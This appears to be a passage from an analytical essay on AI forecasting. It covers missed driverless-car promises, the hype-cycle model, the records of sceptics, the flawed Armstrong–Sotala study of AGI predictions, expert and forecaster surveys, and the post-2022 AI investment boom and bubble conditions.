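Money more clearly influenced the promises about cars. General Motors said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford said the same for 2021, as techyes recounts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reports that eighteen had fallen due by the start of 2026 and none had come true. If each forecast had independently had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all eighteen failing would have been about 1 in 262,000. The executives were evidently far too confident, and they probably all made the same mistake.

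People who expected self-driving cars soon underestimated rare cases. Driving is mostly routine, and by 2017 test cars handled the routine well, but unusual situations caused trouble. Brooks (2025) gives the example of an overturned double trailer, which a system may fail to recognise because it has seen too few of them.

Such cases are easy to underestimate. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. Together they come up once every 1,000 miles. A 20-mile demonstration would run into one only about 2% of the time, so it would nearly always look perfect. A test fleet that drove a million miles would meet about 1,000 odd situations but miss about 90% of the kinds. Engineers who fixed one kind completely would remove only one ten-thousandth of the problem.

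Safety is also hard to demonstrate because human drivers rarely hurt anyone. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles, on the streets where Waymo, Google's sister company, runs its driverless taxis. Driving a test car 100,000 miles without injuring anybody is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

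Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare its safety record with that of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, and the company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, although its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

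Tesla began public rides in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The safety regulator began investigating the car one day after the Austin launch.

Rare cases are still a problem for self-driving cars. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways because the cars kept driving into construction zones, even though the company had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the same fault in June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut among the conditions the cars have failed to handle. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*,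 reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market but continued service on ordinary streets in 15 metropolitan areas.

The cars also get human help. During the power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. So many requests arrived at once that stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks says people believe the cars request help every few miles, but the companies do not publish the figure. The figure matters commercially because the main attraction of a driverless taxi was saving the cost of a driver.

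The executives were therefore right that cars could drive themselves, but wrong by years about when. Some would probably have given early dates regardless of what their engineers had found. In late 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised unsupervised driving for the following year. By Brooks's count, he had made that promise eleven years in a row. Tesla was meanwhile using it to sell software to customers. Driverless Teslas did start carrying passengers in Texas in 2026, but this is weak evidence that Musk could predict the date, since anyone who repeats a promise every year will eventually be right if it is possible at all.

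### Gartner's hype cycle

Many people expected AI to follow the *hype cycle*, a curve that Gartner introduced in 1995. It shows expectations of a new technology rising steeply, collapsing, and then recovering to a moderate level. Driverless cars fit its five stages fairly well, but deep learning as a whole does not:

| Stage | What should happen | Driverless cars | Deep learning as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
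| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough attracts attention before there are useful products | Google's test cars, from 2009 | The 2012 ImageNet result |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Publicity runs ahead of results | Executives' promises, about 2015 to 2018 | Forecasts like Hinton's, about 2016 |
| Trough of disillusionment | Products disappoint, interest falls and firms fail | Missed dates; General Motors closes its taxi company Cruise in 2024 | No general trough |
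| Slope of enlightenment | Survivors learn what the technology is good for | Waymo's growth since 2024 | Hard to identify |
| Plateau of productivity | Ordinary customers adopt it widely | Only in some cities | Translation, speech recognition and photo search, while expectations were still rising |

The stages overlap even for self-driving cars, since Cruise closed in the same year that Waymo expanded rapidly. Deep learning was in everyday use by 2021, before its publicity had peaked, although the model requires the peak to come first.

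Van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), and found that the pattern of hype varied widely. They argue that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact, from single projects to the technology as a whole. This helps explain why deep learning had no trough. Missed dates for driverless cars hurt particular companies, but investors could point to successes in translation or Go as reasons to keep believing in the general method. Investors in expert systems had fewer such successes to point to in the late 1980s.

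In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for evidence of the cycle in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. They suggest that researchers keep the idea of hype, disappointment and recovery but study it within other models of how technologies develop, with or without Gartner's curve.

The model does serve as a useful warning that early enthusiasm tends to run ahead of products. In 2017 that was a good reason to distrust the carmakers' dates. But the curve has no fixed timescale, so it can't be used to predict when a peak will come, how deep the trough will be or whether the technology will recover. Observers often recognise a peak only after expectations have fallen. Anyone who decided around 2018 that AI had peaked, and waited for the trough, would have missed a much larger boom.

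### How the sceptics did

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made a forecast with the same weakness. In *AI and Its New Winter*, Floridi (2020) wrote that "winter will return" but gave no date, so the forecast can never be proved wrong, and investors could not use it to decide when to sell. He described a winter as a time when business and the media drop their unreasonable hopes, investors become more discerning, and journalists move on to other topics. By that description there has been no AI winter since. Private investment in AI fell in 2022 but soon recovered, and journalists kept writing about the subject.

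In March 2022, Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. He wrote, more cautiously than the title suggests, that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He cited evidence that making language models larger improved their fluency more than their truthfulness or common sense. When he and a colleague gave OpenAI's model GPT-3 a story about someone adding a little grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying. He thought that progress would require combining neural networks with *symbol manipulation*, which uses the explicit rules and variables of ordinary programs.

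Deep learning did not hit a wall. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and by 2026 a deep network could complete most tasks on a demanding test of computer use. Current models easily answer questions like the one about the juice. Marcus's case against relying on size alone was stronger, because companies also trained their models on human ratings and taught them to reason at length before answering. Many systems now also write and run ordinary programs. This resembles the combination he recommended, except that the network learned from data how to write the programs.

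He was also right that radiologists had kept their jobs, and that unusual cases would be the main difficulty for driverless cars. But he also said that deep learning was not good enough where one error could kill someone. Waymo's cars still make such errors, yet according to the company's figures they injure far fewer people than human drivers.

Brooks is the easiest sceptic to score because he published dated forecasts in 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. His forecasts held up well against the carmakers'. But he also said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, he admitted, looked and felt like this. He does not count it, because people help the cars remotely and the choice of stopping places is still limited. That is fair if "driverless" means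 without any human help, as it did when he made the forecast. But for passengers who only want a car with no driver in it, the service arrived about eight years before the earliest date he gave.

His broader warnings have been less accurate. In January 2024 he wrote that another AI winter might be "just around the corner" (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024), but nearly three years later none had come. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he would not be surprised if it never did. Eight months later, Tesla's Cybercab was carrying members of the public. Musk's long record of broken promises was a good reason to ignore the dates he gave, but it was not evidence that the car would fail.

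## Is strong AI always predicted to be twenty years away?

There is a joke that strong AI, in the loose sense of machines with general human-level ability, is twenty years away and always will be. If forecasts had always followed that pattern, they would be almost useless as evidence, because people would have given the same answer whatever machines could do at the time.

### The study behind the joke

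*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had gathered them from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster thought human-level AI was 50% likely if they gave one.

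Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions most often placed strong AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that nothing distinguished the experts' dates from those of non-experts, or from past failures.

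Even at face value, these figures don't support the word "always", since about two thirds of the predictions fell outside the most common range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. The resemblance to failed predictions is also partly a selection effect, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 forecast that AI was sixty years away could not be among the failures, however wrong it was.

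Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the law.

### An error in a spreadsheet

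In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached the prediction, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". They had counted the 62 predictions marked "expert authority" as experts' predictions and the other 33 as non-experts'.

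But "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, therefore counted as an expert, while Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, did not. Five people, among them Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

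Armstrong then repeated the analysis with forecasters sorted by who they were:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 15, 22 and 8 forecasts. With groups that small, a gap like the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers could easily arise by chance.

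The study never compared experts with outsiders, so it cannot support the claim that the two were no different. The clustering finding still holds, but is weaker. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but only about a quarter of AI researchers outside the AGI community had chosen that range. The original comparison also accidentally showed that people who appealed to expert authority gave much the same dates as people who used other methods. Grace didn't find this surprising, since the same forecaster often did both on different occasions.

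The study is still influential. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a methods review for the research organisation RAND, cite it as evidence of a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. They warn that the dataset is limited but do not mention the correction, though the finding they cite partly survived it.

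### When a moving date is reasonable

Forecasts that keep putting strong AI the same number of years away are not always biased. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. If human-level AI required only a known amount of computing power, forecasters could work out roughly when it would be affordable. The predicted date should then stay the same as time passes, and the number of years left should shrink.

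Insights are different. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that nobody in 2012 could sensibly have put a date on. Suppose that AI depends on an idea of this kind, and that somebody has a 3.4% chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that it is still missing after twenty years is:

(1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.50

Someone who believed this in 1970 should have said that AI had an even chance of arriving within twenty years. If nobody had found the idea by 1990, the same person could make the same forecast again without having made a mistake.

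This defence is limited because nobody knows the yearly chance in advance, and each decade without success is a reason to think it is lower than it seemed. The predicted wait should therefore grow unless good news offsets the failures. It did grow in Good's forecasts between 1962 and 1970. Predicting "twenty years" in both 1970 and 2010 was reasonable only for someone who thought faster computers, or some other advance, had made up for forty years of failure.

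### Who names a date

Published forecasts come from a small and unusual set of people. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a collection that MIRI's contractors had assembled. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that a writer named Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three sources make up 71% of the total and leave 19 others. (Muehlhauser gives 29, which must be a slip, because the figures would then add up to 75.)

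The futurists discussed the future of technology on mailing lists called Extropy Chat and SL4, or corresponded with people who did. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that someone looking for forecasts who had friends in machine learning might have found quite different ones.

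This is good evidence of selection. People who think AI is near are more likely to work on it and to publish a date, and the compilers were also more likely to know them. The 1972 survey asked computer scientists regardless of whether they had published a forecast, and only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years. A count of published forecasts is therefore a poor guide to how many informed people agreed with the optimists, though selection doesn't make the optimists wrong.

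*Deference* is harder to establish. Members of a close-knit circle may adopt one another's dates, in which case 18 forecasts could contain little more information than two or three. The futurists were in contact, and nearly half of those in Armstrong's table chose the same range. But they might have joined the same mailing lists because they already agreed, and the collection doesn't show whether the agreement or the contact came first.

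Another problem is lack of feedback. According to research summarised by Armstrong and Sotala, experts do well at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 has had no direct feedback and may never have tested the impressions behind the forecast.

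### Asking everybody

Surveys can reduce selection bias by asking a whole profession, including people who would never have volunteered a date. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey defined HLMI as the ability to do most human professions, not all of them.

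Grace's surveys use the stricter definition, which covers every task. She and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, two of them in the first two rounds, and added four more publication venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45 years away) | 2136 (120 years) |
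| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) |

None of these answers is twenty years. The predicted date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the predicted wait shortened by about six years instead of staying constant.

Surveys have their own selection problem, because most people don't reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only 15% of those invited took part in 2023. To avoid attracting mainly enthusiasts, the organisers described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and they paid respondents. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people quit because the questions annoyed them. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The organisers did find that people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected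 HLMI sooner than others and were less likely to reply, which would make the published date slightly too late.

The wording of the questions is a much bigger problem. In every round, the forecast date for full automation of labour, the question about occupations, was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full automation date moved 28 years later. It is hard to see what discovery about AI could have caused both changes.

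The survey told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues therefore misread it when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a difference that would explain much of the gap. Grace and colleagues also tried a third method, in which they asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it, and extrapolated. The median estimate was 19 more years, fairly close to the direct forecast for HLMI and far from the one for full automation.

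The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each set of answers and to merge the curves. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% but the median is 10%. Grace and colleagues used averages, so a minority with very confident views could move the result a lot.

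### Did the dates follow the evidence?

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer, and this time the forecast for full automation moved in the same direction, by 48 years. The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Wording affects forecasts, but it can't explain this shift because the questions were the same. The larger pool of respondents doesn't explain it either, because people from the original two conferences gave similar answers to those from the new venues.

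Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The predicted dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, came forward by one year on average. This is partly because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. But the difference also suggests that the new models changed researchers' general outlook more than their view of any one problem.

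In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared researchers' milestone forecasts from 2016 and 2022. The predicted dates had moved later by a median of three years. That is halfway between the zero years expected if the researchers had kept to their original dates and the six expected if they had kept predicting that the milestones were the same number of years away. The researchers had also been slow to notice earlier progress.

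Alexander suggests that people choose a time frame for how it sounds. They can say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but good people are working on it, and the phrase works equally well in 2016 and 2022. Psychologists would call this a form of *anchoring*, in which a familiar number pulls an estimate towards it. Anchoring did little harm to accuracy in the first survey, where the experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The experts also correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

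The same habit led to large errors in 2022. The median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander's three referees judged that a program had reached that standard in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had thought were four to ten years away. Anchoring is probably not the whole explanation, since many respondents worked on other problems and may not have known about the poker program. Specialists in one branch of AI were evidently not following the other branches closely.

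Professional forecasters reacted sooner but more erratically. On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, the predicted date for a fairly undemanding form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, and fell again in April 2022 when Google published results for a language model called PaLM, which mostly confirmed that making models larger still improved them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected the forecast. Grace's respondents, by contrast, kept the same date for HLMI in the 2022 survey, which they answered after PaLM's results were published, and changed it only once ChatGPT was famous.

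Alexander quotes an explanation from Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI employee, who said that people often change their forecasts because they have thought harder about the arguments, but that it takes a "splashy" event to make them do so. If he is right, the forecasts do respond to evidence, but with a delay that depends on publicity, so a sudden drop in the median forecast need not reflect a sudden advance in AI.

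Surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this significant because they regard the methods as independent, but they are only partly independent. The best-known model, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, estimates when it will be affordable to train a system with as much computing power as the human brain. In 2020 it gave a median of about 2052. Two years later Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected. Forecasters on Metaculus and, later, Grace's respondents were also changing their minds because of these systems. The agreement is still worth something, but it is closer to three groups responding to the same evidence than to three separate pieces of evidence.

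### The latest panel

Grace ran a fourth round of her survey in 2024, but AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures from a panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

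The panel's date of 2050 doesn't show that experts have grown more cautious since Grace's 2023 survey, which gave 2047. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, and its definition of AGI leaves out physical work. Panelists were also asked, unusually, when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which might happen some time after it does. And 2050 is the median date only if that agreement comes by 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore nearer to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the unconditional 50% date would be somewhere in the late 2050s.

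Small changes in a question's format can matter even more than this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. It was about 750,000 times smaller when they were asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples of other unlikely events. Dates for AGI are probably less sensitive to format than estimates of tiny probabilities, but the gap suggests that some respondents may have had little in mind before they read the question.

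The panel surveys the same people each time, so a change in the results can't come from a change in who replied. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Despite nine months of rapid progress in AI, 74% of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within a point of their earlier rating, while 15% raised it by more and 11% lowered it by more.

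### People who expect AGI soon

The same mechanisms may affect people with much shorter timelines. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on threats to humanity's survival gave the date by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

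Selection alone could explain much of the difference between that forecast and the expert panel's 2050. Few people build a career on the dangers of AGI if they think it is fifty years away. Few people with that view probably join companies that exist to build AGI, either, and the staff of those companies also have a financial interest in believing they will succeed. As with the futurists of the 1990s, this makes their agreement weaker evidence, but they could still be right.

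Deference could explain the narrow spread of the answers, but so could shared evidence or selective invitations. There is some evidence against strong deference among researchers. They seem to adopt their colleagues' views on how AI will develop more readily than their predictions of when. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers gave similar accounts of how AI would first speed up their programming, then take over parts of projects, and eventually run whole cycles of research. Almost all were willing to discuss the "intelligence explosion" that might follow, but they differed widely on when it would happen and how fast. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

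Inside knowledge may also matter less than outsiders suppose. Kokotajlo said that joining OpenAI shortened his timelines, mostly because he thought the question through again and not because of what he learned there. He is one person, and others may have seen more, but his account is a reason not to assume that employees who predict early dates are relying on secret results.

These groups clearly aren't anchored on twenty years. Metaculus forecasters put AGI about fifty years away in 2020 and about seven years away in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. But predicting a shorter interval could also become a habit, which would show up as a predicted date that keeps slipping. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he put models that perform like Nobel laureates in several fields one to two years away. This isn't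 necessarily a slip, because his 2024 date was only the earliest he thought possible. It would be a slip if he still said "one to two years" in 2028.

Short-range forecasts might provide the feedback that long-range ones lack. The expert panel's median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. By May 8, the testing organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so progress was faster than the panel expected.

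That is a weak reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much it requires beyond high scores.

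## The investment boom since 2022

ChatGPT and GPT-4 led many researchers to bring their forecasts forward and attracted far more money than any earlier AI boom. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more in April 2025, the largest single round by a private technology start-up until then. That is nearly a hundred times the cost of the whole Fifth Generation project, before adjusting for inflation. OpenAI's rival Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

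AI customers in the 1980s mostly wanted narrow tools, and hardly anyone published a date for human-level machines. Since 2022, the companies raising money have also said that general intelligence is near, so this belief may be helping to attract investment.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how predictions about a technology affect its development. In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

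1. Researchers or companies promise that a technology will do something valuable.
2. The promise attracts money, staff and allies, who make plans that depend on it.
3. Those plans turn the promise into a requirement. The people who made it now have to deliver, and their competitors feel they must keep up.
4. The requirement decides which projects get resources, and so changes what people build.

One example is Moore's law, the prediction by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers planned their research around the prediction, partly because each expected its competitors to do the same, and it held for more than fifty years.

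According to Barkett's summary in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Borup and others argued in a 2006 review that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true. Carmakers' promises about driverless cars attracted plenty of money and talent, but the carmakers still missed every date they had given.

### Studies of what AI leaders write

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term *deep hype* for promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, which people can hardly check now. Ordinary hype is usually about a product and fades when the product disappoints. Nine kinds of uncertainty protect deep hype about AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Because the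 timing is uncertain, for instance, promoters can say that AGI is close enough to need money now but distant enough that nobody has to explain why it hasn't arrived. This suits venture capital firms, which look for start-ups that might grow enormously and accept that many will fail.

The idea explains why a vague goal can survive many disappointments, but it fits some of its own examples badly. Shane Legg of DeepMind said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is now two years away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also named years. People can check forecasts like these, at least against the speaker's own definition. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but never compares the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds. The paper calls AGI a fiction partly on the grounds that it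 is not technically feasible, which is the point in dispute.

Barkett compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same four moves in both:

- The author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
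- The author makes AGI look inevitable. Altman presents the "Intelligence Age" as the next step after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- The author admits to risks, but the admission changes nothing in the forecast.
- The author's company seems indispensable, although the essay hardly mentions it and leaves out competitors, investors and revenue.

Barkett argues that two rivals with different styles would not have converged like this unless their position had led them to. That may be right, but two essays are a small sample, and Barkett accepts that imitation may explain part of the resemblance. It would help to compare the essays with forecasts by people who had no company to finance. I. J. Good, for example, predicted machines far beyond any human intellect in the 1960s, so people can make sweeping forecasts without having investors to attract.

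The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in Tech Policy Press that the vagueness of "AGI" lets people treat a program that is good at predicting words as if it could run social services, do science alone or solve climate change. They say people then use this imagined program to excuse present decisions. Their examples include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that nobody need worry about AI's emissions because AGI would take care of the climate. They also think promises of AGI helped to motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres.

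Schmidt's argument is bad even if AGI is near, because the emissions are certain and AGI's help with the climate is not. But Bender and Hanna's case against the technology itself is weaker now than when they made it in June 2025, because by late 2026 language models were producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. People can benefit from using a vague term even while the systems it describes keep improving.

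None of this work tests whether the language changed anybody's mind. Barkett says so, and Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical. To show that talk of AGI brought in the money, one would need to know what investors would have done without that talk.

Events since September 2026 provide a rough test of whether talk of AGI is enough to attract investors. That month OpenAI's president welcomed the world to the AGI era. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that at the start of December the company was still struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Among businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying Anthropic had meanwhile risen from 16.6% to 44.8% in a year, while the share paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6%. The declaration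 was evidently not enough for investors, who seem to have cared more about customers, though OpenAI might have done even worse without it.

### AGI in a contract and a prospectus

For several years AGI also had a legal meaning in OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI existed. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object.

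A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test for AGI. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published by Notes from the Circus, cites documents reported by The Information under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This is a strange measure of intelligence because profit also depends on competition. A system that could do any job might never pass if ten competitors sold something equally good, while a much less capable one might pass if it had a monopoly. When Altman wrote about the approach of AGI in February 2025, he added a footnote saying that he did not mean to alter the definitions in the Microsoft agreement.

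In October 2025 the companies announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. By September 2026, according to Brockman, AGI no longer triggered anything under the contract, so his declaration that month had no effect on it. The October 2025 terms would have required the panel to verify his declaration, and it would have failed the 2023 test because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter.

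Public offerings constrain companies' claims in a different way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In its prospectus of October 26, Anthropic said that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to better protect it against theft, and it listed safety measures among the things that could reduce its revenue. On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successor. The shares rose about 7% that morning.

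Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that investors evidently did not see six weeks' delay as a cost. But index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so it is hard to say how much of its rise was due to the essay. A warning is better evidence when it costs the speaker money. The delay probably did cost Anthropic something, but outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they cannot tell how much.

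### Did the warnings help to raise the money?

Many of the people who warned that AGI was near had nothing to sell. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that these safety advocates wanted to slow AI down but gave its developers free publicity. He thinks the advocates made companies rich on a promise the companies had not kept, and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

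There is good evidence that warnings about AI helped early AI companies attract investment. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people giving such warnings, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Those companies had no products at the time, so a few people's beliefs could make a large difference. It is harder to credit the warnings with the much larger sums invested since 2022, because by then investors could try ChatGPT and see how many people paid for it.

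One reply is that the advocates were reporting what was happening. The blogger Zvi makes this point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* about people inside the companies, who had been saying loudly that what they saw alarmed them, though he does not address Marcus. In 2026 METR investigated Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected this.

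Anyone who accurately warns that a technology is dangerously powerful can hardly avoid advertising its power. Marcus's charge is therefore strongest where advocates exaggerated. He thinks they did, and wrote in the summer of 2025 that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test". Those timelines end in 2027 and 2028, so the question is still open.

### Four conditions for a bubble

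In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared past technologies and identified four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

It is very uncertain how AI will make money, and for whom, so optimists and pessimists can read the same facts differently. Business spending on AI through Ramp jumped 42% in July 2026 and then grew only 1.5% across August and September, even though customers kept using more. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% to 6.3% in about a year, which suggests that employees still start most of the work during office hours. Investors had hoped that AI agents working around the clock would drive up demand.

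*Firms tied to one technology* make it easy for investors to bet on the story about that technology. Until recently, most people could invest in AI mainly through companies with other large businesses, such as Microsoft and Google. Anthropic's listing has changed that, and OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027. This condition has therefore been met much more fully since November.

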